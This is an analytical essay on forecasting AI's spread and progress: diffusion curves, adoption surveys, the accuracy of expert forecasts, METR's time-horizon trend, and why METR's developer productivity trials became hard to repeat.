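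A good fit to an S-curve doesn't show that people are copying each other. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) explain in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that some models produce the curve from influence between adopters and others from differences among them. Suppose every firm already knows about a machine and buys it when the price falls below what the machine is worth to that firm. If most firms value it at about the same amount, a steadily falling price will also produce an S-curve. This matters for policy because a public warning might slow adoption that spreads by word of mouth but do little about adoption that follows the price.

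### Why early figures leave the ceiling open

Two hypothetical products each start with 1 per cent of the population and follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.8 a year. One will level off at 30 per cent and the other at 90 per cent.

| Years after the start | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 14% | 19% |
| 8 | 29% | 78% |

After two years the products are 0.4 percentage points apart. That gap is too small to detect with a survey of a thousand people, which has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at that level. The slower product doesn't start to slow down until just after year four. Forecasting is harder in practice, because nobody knows the growth rate exactly and the ceiling may move, as it did in western Nebraska.

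A slowdown in adoption can also be mistaken for a ceiling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on Census Bureau figures, in which AI use at large American companies had slipped from about 14 per cent to about 12. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The Bureau had broadened its question in the meantime, so the new figures are not comparable with the old ones, but under the new question AI use at large companies rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

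### How long countries take

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 major technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 47 years, or 45 in the version they published in 2010. They also found that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones throughout the past two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers.

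Individual cases varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for more than half of this variation, and differences between countries for less than a fifth. This makes forecasting harder, because forecasters know a lot about the countries but have no track record for the new technology.

Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 for mechanical spindles to 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure is weak evidence that a digital technology like AI will now take about two years to reach a new country. 4G began in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so the sample cannot yet include a country that took twenty years. The 4G figures also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they have a phone.

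The starting date is somewhat arbitrary too. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years, but people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. For AI, one could measure the lag from the research of the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a difference of about seventy years.

A more basic problem is that these studies are about successes. Fink and colleagues, like the earlier researchers whose method they follow, chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Rogers worried about this bias and deliberately described failures. In one, a health worker spent two years urging about 200 families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, and persuaded eleven. A forecaster can learn from studies of successful technologies how long success takes, but not how likely it is. AI as a whole has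 clearly caught on, so the bias matters more for particular uses of it, such as diagnosing patients, which could still fail to spread.

Whether a technology's spread follows an S-curve also depends on what researchers count. At best, the curve describes how many people have started using a technology, not how much they use it. The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100 per cent, for example, but the number of calls can go on rising. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the logistic pattern disappeared when they accounted for how intensively people used each technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology while falling further behind in how widely they use it.

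### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly relies on the difference between having a technology and using it well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its biggest economic effects will take decades. They accept that AI methods may improve very quickly, but argue that somebody then has to turn a method into a product, people have to change their habits to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the gains didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station.

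Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and their regulators good reasons to go slowly.

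The evidence about decisions concerns systems that institutions formally adopted, and I think this is where the argument is most exposed.

Doctors can ask a chatbot a question on their phones without a hospital committee's approval. The American Medical Association found that 66 per cent of the doctors it surveyed used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, though much of that use was for paperwork.

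AI also needs no new wiring, which is another reason to expect it to spread faster than electricity did. Most people already own a device that runs it, and software companies can add it to programs that offices use every day. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly reply that making a product available is not the same as getting people to use it. A stronger argument is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down anywhere, so each one has to learn by trial and error. That will slow adoption, but how much depends on how good the agents are, and they have improved a lot since 2025.

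*AI is not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but readers' motives have no bearing on how fast AI spreads. One product launch has no bearing on it either, and adoption figures are a better test. On their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people.

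### What the adoption figures count

The trouble is that there are so many of them. These American estimates all date from around the end of 2025:

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Businesses | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers | People who use generative AI at work | 41% |
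| Workers | People who used it at work daily in the past week | 12% |
| Executives | Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

The 32 per cent comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the other figures come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys sample different groups and count different things. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than fifty employees, while the largest 0.9 per cent employ more than half of the workforce and use AI the most. Counting firms therefore gives a much lower figure than counting their workers.

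Weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes only about a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78 per cent. So Allen's other explanations probably matter more than the note suggests. Senior executives may know more about their company's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to say that their company uses it. Some employees also use AI without telling their managers.

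The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a bakery that uses it to write advertisements. The Economic Innovation Group reports that the share answering yes rose from 10 per cent that September to 17.3 per cent in November, after the Bureau began asking about any business function. Surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe in AI use, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces this discrepancy to wording, as the main European survey had apparently asked the broader question all along.

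Improving a survey question can make its results harder to compare with earlier ones. A Census economist who opposed the rewording told the payments company Ramp that it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Less than a year later, the Bureau had to change the wording again because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes was 24.6 per cent just before this second change and 24.2 per cent just after it, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of firms now say they don't know, up from 10 or 11 per cent in late 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name is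 the reason.

Companies' own records avoid some of these problems and add others. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's data to count about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and found that more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. These logs don't depend on memory, but they cover one company's product and can count a person with two accounts twice. Ramp, a fairly new payments firm, tracks which of its customers pay for AI, and more than 40 per cent did in the autumn of 2025. This figure leaves out free use, and companies that choose a newer payments firm are probably keener on technology than most.

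The share of people or firms using AI does not show how much they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. A regional survey in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* found that more than 60 per cent of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40 per cent the year before, but usually with only a small share of their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, put the share of working hours at 5.7 per cent by August 2025.

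Both sides have some support. AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one presumably used it a lot. Measured by hours of use, AI has spread more slowly than one would think from the headlines, but the hours are rising.

None of these surveys tests the prediction about dangerous uses, because they count a clinic that uses AI to send appointment reminders the same as one that lets it choose a treatment. Health care and social assistance businesses reported slightly more AI use than average in early October 2026, at 27.6 per cent, but this does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. Testing their claim would require counting the decisions that AI substantially influences.

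### What a regulator can use

A diffusion curve is good enough for planning a year ahead. The Census figure rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 40 per cent can both pass through these points. They give about 35 and 31 per cent for October 2027, which is close enough for an agency deciding how many inspectors to hire, but 80 and 40 per cent for October 2031. Growth sped up during 2026, which counts somewhat against the lower ceiling, but the figure can jump by a point or more in a single survey, and the Bureau has since changed the question. An agency could record both forecasts now and check which is closer to the next year's figures.

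Griliches's work also suggests that if profit determines how fast and how far a technology spreads, a rule that makes AI more expensive to use should slow its adoption most where it is barely profitable. The fixed cost of an annual audit, for example, would probably deter a small clinic long before it deterred a hospital chain. That might be good or bad, depending on which of them uses AI more safely, and a curve fitted to past adoption doesn't show which does.

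The curve also doesn't reflect changes in the technology itself. A company that told the Census Bureau in 2024 that it used AI may have meant a chatbot that drafted letters. The same company may now use an agent that can send payments, but it would still give the same answer. A safety regulator would learn more by asking what the system is allowed to do without a person's approval.

Harm from bad medical advice should grow roughly in line with how many people ask for it, so an adoption curve is a sensible starting point for predicting it. For some other dangers, the number of users hardly matters. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the danger begins when the first capable and malicious person gets access to it, while adoption is still close to zero. An accident inside the company developing a model could happen before the model has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor think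 the risks come mainly from deployment, so they see slow diffusion as giving society more time to respond. A regulator worried about biological weapons or accidents during development should not count on having that time.

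## How accurate have experts been about society and about AI?

An adoption curve can help an agency decide how many inspectors to hire next year, but most of what a regulator wants to know can't be calculated from a curve or formula, such as the chance that voters will turn against AI or that a new law will make laboratories more careful. Governments usually put such questions to experts. Over the past decade or so, researchers have been recording experts' predictions and checking them against what happens.

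### Social scientists against simple rules

The largest test of social scientists' forecasts began in the first spring of the Covid-19 pandemic. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave 86 teams monthly figures from January 2017 to March 2020 on twelve features of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation and several measures of racial and gender bias. The teams made 359 forecasts for the twelve months from May 2020. That November, 120 teams, many of them new, used more recent data to make 546 forecasts for the last six of those months.

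To compare errors across such different subjects, the organisers divided each team's average error by the average size of the monthly change in the earlier data. If support for a party had usually moved by half a point a month, and a team missed by two points on average, the team scored 4. Average scores for the twelve subjects ranged from about 1 to nearly 6 in the first tournament.

That benchmark is harsh because it compares forecasts of a pandemic year with the calm months before it. But the organisers also compared the social scientists with 802 members of the public and three mechanical rules, all tested on the same pandemic period. The rules were simple: predict the historical average, let the figure move at random from its last value, or extend a straight line. Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public, although they did better on life satisfaction, polarisation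 and two measures of gender bias. They beat all three rules on only one of twelve subjects in the first tournament and five in the second. On polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half theirs.

Teams were more accurate when they had published research on the subject, had entered forecasting competitions before, used past data or kept their statistical model simple. About half the teams used no data model and relied on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. A team's confidence had no relation to its accuracy. But all these traits together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of subject did. Subjects that had fluctuated more in the past were harder to forecast.

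The tournaments don't show that social science is useless. The teams had to forecast when national averages would move and by how much, which depends on events as well as on causes. Measures of bias against African Americans shifted after a policeman murdered George Floyd in late May 2020, just after the first forecasts were due. A psychologist could have known a lot about what changes racial attitudes and still have failed to forecast that shift.

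### Predicting one family at a time

Individual lives are even harder to forecast than averages. The sociologist Matthew Salganik, who urged his colleagues to measure their inability to predict, organised the Fragile Families Challenge to do this and published the results with his colleagues in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 facts about each. They gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and, for half the families, six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

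The organisers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average),

so a perfect set of predictions gets 1 and a team that guesses the average for everyone gets 0. The best teams, many of them using machine learning, reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four facts about each family, chosen by a sociologist, did almost as well.

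After later interviewing forty of the families, some of the organisers concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms, though better data might help. An agency trying to predict which chatbot users will come to harm should not expect a score much above 0.2 either, although it may be able to estimate quite well how many will.

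### Predicting the results of experiments

Experts have done better at predicting what an experiment will find, which is a kind of conditional prediction. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which nearly 10,000 people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under various incentives, such as more pay or a donation to charity. They showed 208 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the other fifteen. The academics' average prediction correlated 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual predictions. Students and members of the public were almost as good at ranking the incentives.

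Researchers can also often predict which published results will replicate. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, after letting other researchers bet on the outcomes. The bets implied that 63 per cent would replicate, and 62 per cent did.

Experts' predictions have been much less accurate for trials in ordinary life. A 2021 study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges, including experts in public health and behavioural science, could not predict which programmes would work best. One reason may be that the programmes' effects were small and similar, whereas paying people more to press keys has a large and obvious effect. But small effects are not the whole explanation, because experts have also been wrong about a large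 one. They expected AI to save experienced programmers nearly 40 per cent of their time, but when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, timed such programmers in early 2025, they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

Most proposed AI rules are more like the gym programmes than the keyboard task, because they involve modest changes to busy people's routines. An agency could still ask experts to predict the results before each trial of a rule. This would take little effort, and comparing their predictions with the results would show over time which kinds of rule they can give useful advice on.

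### AI forecasts before 2025

Early AI researchers expected progress to come faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, whose work on election forecasts appeared earlier, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Since about 2016, by contrast, experts' errors about AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates. In that year's survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when a machine could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, and the actual best score was 50.3 per cent.

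The best-documented case is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. For this and three other AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

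Superforecasters probably did badly here because they tend to assume that things will mostly stay as they are, a habit that usually serves them well. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

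### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had more data by the end of 2024, and on capability it seems to have helped. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
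| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

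Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and all five were far closer than an assumption of no change. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress, yet they overestimated only one benchmark and guessed about half the true figure for revenue. They also expected the public to worry much more than it did.

The survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from AI persuasion became impossible to answer in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of categories. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons would rise to "high", and it did. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected that no AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting before 2030, but a model had already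 done so.

The institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which forecasts the adoption of AI as well as its capabilities. According to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the panel expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent. That forecast cannot be scored yet, but one about mathematics can. The panel gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. A single surprise of this size is weak evidence about the panel's calibration.

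Readers can also mistake what the panel forecast. The experts estimated what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. Aigazine reports their answer, 23 per cent, as the odds of rapid progress, but an expert could give that answer while being sure that progress will be slow. After readers pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

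Forecasts about politics have been less accurate than forecasts about technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 story about the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. The two works have overlapping authors, so the pattern could be limited to their forecasts, but the 2025 survey showed a similar one.

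The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to judge because the predictions had no stated probabilities. Being right about half the time would be impressive if most of the predicted events had seemed unlikely, but poor if most had seemed safe to predict.

### Why extending a line has often worked

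METR's measure of AI ability gives the clearest comparison between judgement and a ruler. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a task, mostly in software, and then see how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

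The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

In March 2025, extending METR's trend line gave different forecasts for November 2026 depending on the period used. The trend since 2019, with a doubling time of about seven months, gave 7 hours. The models released since 2024 suggested a doubling time of about four months, which gave 32 hours. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison with the actual result is rough, but the forecast from the recent trend did well and the one from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four.

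Experts seem to have kept expecting progress at the old rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 for a stricter version of the measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every seven months would give the same result, while doubling every 3.6 months would give about 7.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

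Judgement can also overestimate progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extended the trend, added a little because it might be speeding up, and predicted a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after one strong result, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. By November the best public models had reached about 27 hours. The new tasks may understate the time horizon Cotra had in mind, but so far the January forecast looks better.

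Popper's argument about knowledge implies that extrapolation has an advantage. Forecasters who reason about what AI will do next year have to imagine discoveries that nobody has made, whereas extending a trend only requires assuming that researchers will keep making discoveries at the usual rate. That assumption is likely to hold while money, chips and staff keep growing. People also neglect data they already have. On Cybench, the benchmark that the 2025 forecasters most underestimated, some respondents reasoned that the test was hard and never looked at how fast scores were rising.

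Still, people remember the lines that kept going. Removing carbon from the air had its hopeful charts too.

### Is the trend a law?

The trend is too uneven to be a law of society. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

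Popper advised finding out what sustains a trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the growth in time horizons to a stage of training in which models learn from automatically checked attempts, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that stage takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. It had not visibly slowed by November 2026. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D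 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure, as METR warns in the full title of its November report. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR was running out of tasks that the best models could fail. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for one model in February had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that uncertainty about how long people take could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if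 the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people.

A bigger doubt is whether the line measures useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's records of the research tasks its own staff give to AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times longer than the one based on OpenAI's records. Naam gets that figure by converting a different index into hours, which adds error, but probably not enough to close the gap. Results on METR's own newer tasks support the same doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

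A regulator can use this trend to forecast a year or so ahead on the kind of task it measures, but not to predict what would happen if conditions changed. If a government capped the computing power that developers may use, for example, the trend would not show how much growth would slow.

### Which forecasts deserve trust

For national averages and benchmark scores over the next year, an official should start with a simple extrapolation, try more than one slope, and ask several experts what could break the trend. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions, which found that large forecasting platforms are well calibrated overall but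 make systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas.

Forecasts of AI's social effects need wider margins of error. Over a single year, forecasters were wrong by a factor of two on revenue and three on public concern. These errors were in opposite directions, so an official cannot correct the forecasts by always adjusting them the same way. Forecasts about a single person or company deserve even less trust, unless the forecaster has inside information.

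There is almost no evidence that expertise helps with long-run forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For nearly the same question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. A good short-run record doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to believe either, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The AI Futures Project notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. This is weak evidence that 2030 is on track, because forecasters who expected human-level AI later did about equally well on the same questions.

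## How long, and where, does a finding about AI use hold?

Experts guessed that AI would save experienced programmers nearly 40 per cent of their time. METR proved them wrong with a randomised trial, usually the best evidence of what a technology does for its users. Yet by early 2026 METR could no longer repeat the trial reliably. Results depend on place as much as on time. Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a sizeable gain in Sierra Leone but only a small one in Tennessee. Applying a result from one time, place or group to another is called transport, and anyone who bases a rule on a trial has to do it.

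### METR's first trial

The trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers, who had worked for five years on average on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve), and paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. METR measured

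S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from +2 to +39. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks that the coin toss assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the programmers had expected them to take, and METR corrected for that.

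The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20 per cent. A survey asking them about the same tasks would therefore have found that AI saved time, when it had actually slowed them down.

METR checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable (programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions), and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Most of these reasons are specific to the setting or to the AI of the time, so Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI might speed up these same programmers.

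*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* shows how little a single trial can establish about programmers in general. If AI's effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, a repeat could have found that tasks took anywhere from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more, even if AI had not improved. That range seems too wide for a repeat with the same people on the same projects, but it is a reason for caution in applying the 19 per cent figure elsewhere, such as to a bank's software department.

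### Why the second trial failed

METR started another study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using AI agents such as Claude Code.

| Who took part | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
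| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. The comparison is inexact because six of the original sixteen are missing from the second row, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently through misreading −18 per cent as another slowdown.

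METR did not trust the new figures either. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

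This makes the estimated saving too small. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, so it saves 30 of the 100 hours. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures only the other six and estimates a saving of 10 per cent instead of 30. Refusals to take part bias the estimate the same way, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Some participants also failed to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the most tedious, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

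METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous TFD (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate the difference. The saving in the data was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. To favour a large figure, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the biggest gainers in the data, which gave a saving of about 20 per cent. METR's 30 to 50 per cent is the share of programmers who withheld *some* tasks, so the share of tasks missing may be well below half. But AI may have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any METR observed, and no reanalysis can rule that out.

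METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Someone willing to work without AI for $150 might refuse for $50, even if AI had not improved. METR's interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but the trial cannot separate the two effects. Offering the old rate to a random half of the newcomers would have helped to separate them.

METR has since considered several other designs. More people might accept the ban if the trial were shorter and better paid. Assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer heavy users would join if they might have to give up AI for the whole trial. METR could also study records of AI use, send out questionnaires, or test what agents can do alone.

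METR has already piloted another option, which is to give everyone the same task. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older one got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to go without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the design compares only two models on one task, and it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

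### What changed between the trials

Most of the change was drift, meaning it would have happened even if METR had never run a trial. The AI improved, programmers learned to use it, and some began choosing different kinds of work because agents did them well.

The drift then caused selection, meaning that the people and tasks in the trial stopped resembling those outside it. As AI improved, being barred from using it became a greater disadvantage. Withholding tasks is arguably also reactivity, since the programmers changed what they submitted because of the trial. But the usual remedy for reactivity, making observation less noticeable, would not have helped, because they objected to the ban, not to being observed.

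Ordinary reactivity may have affected the first trial, since some programmers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. They slowed down by a similar amount to those who used it normally, so overuse probably does not explain the slowdown.

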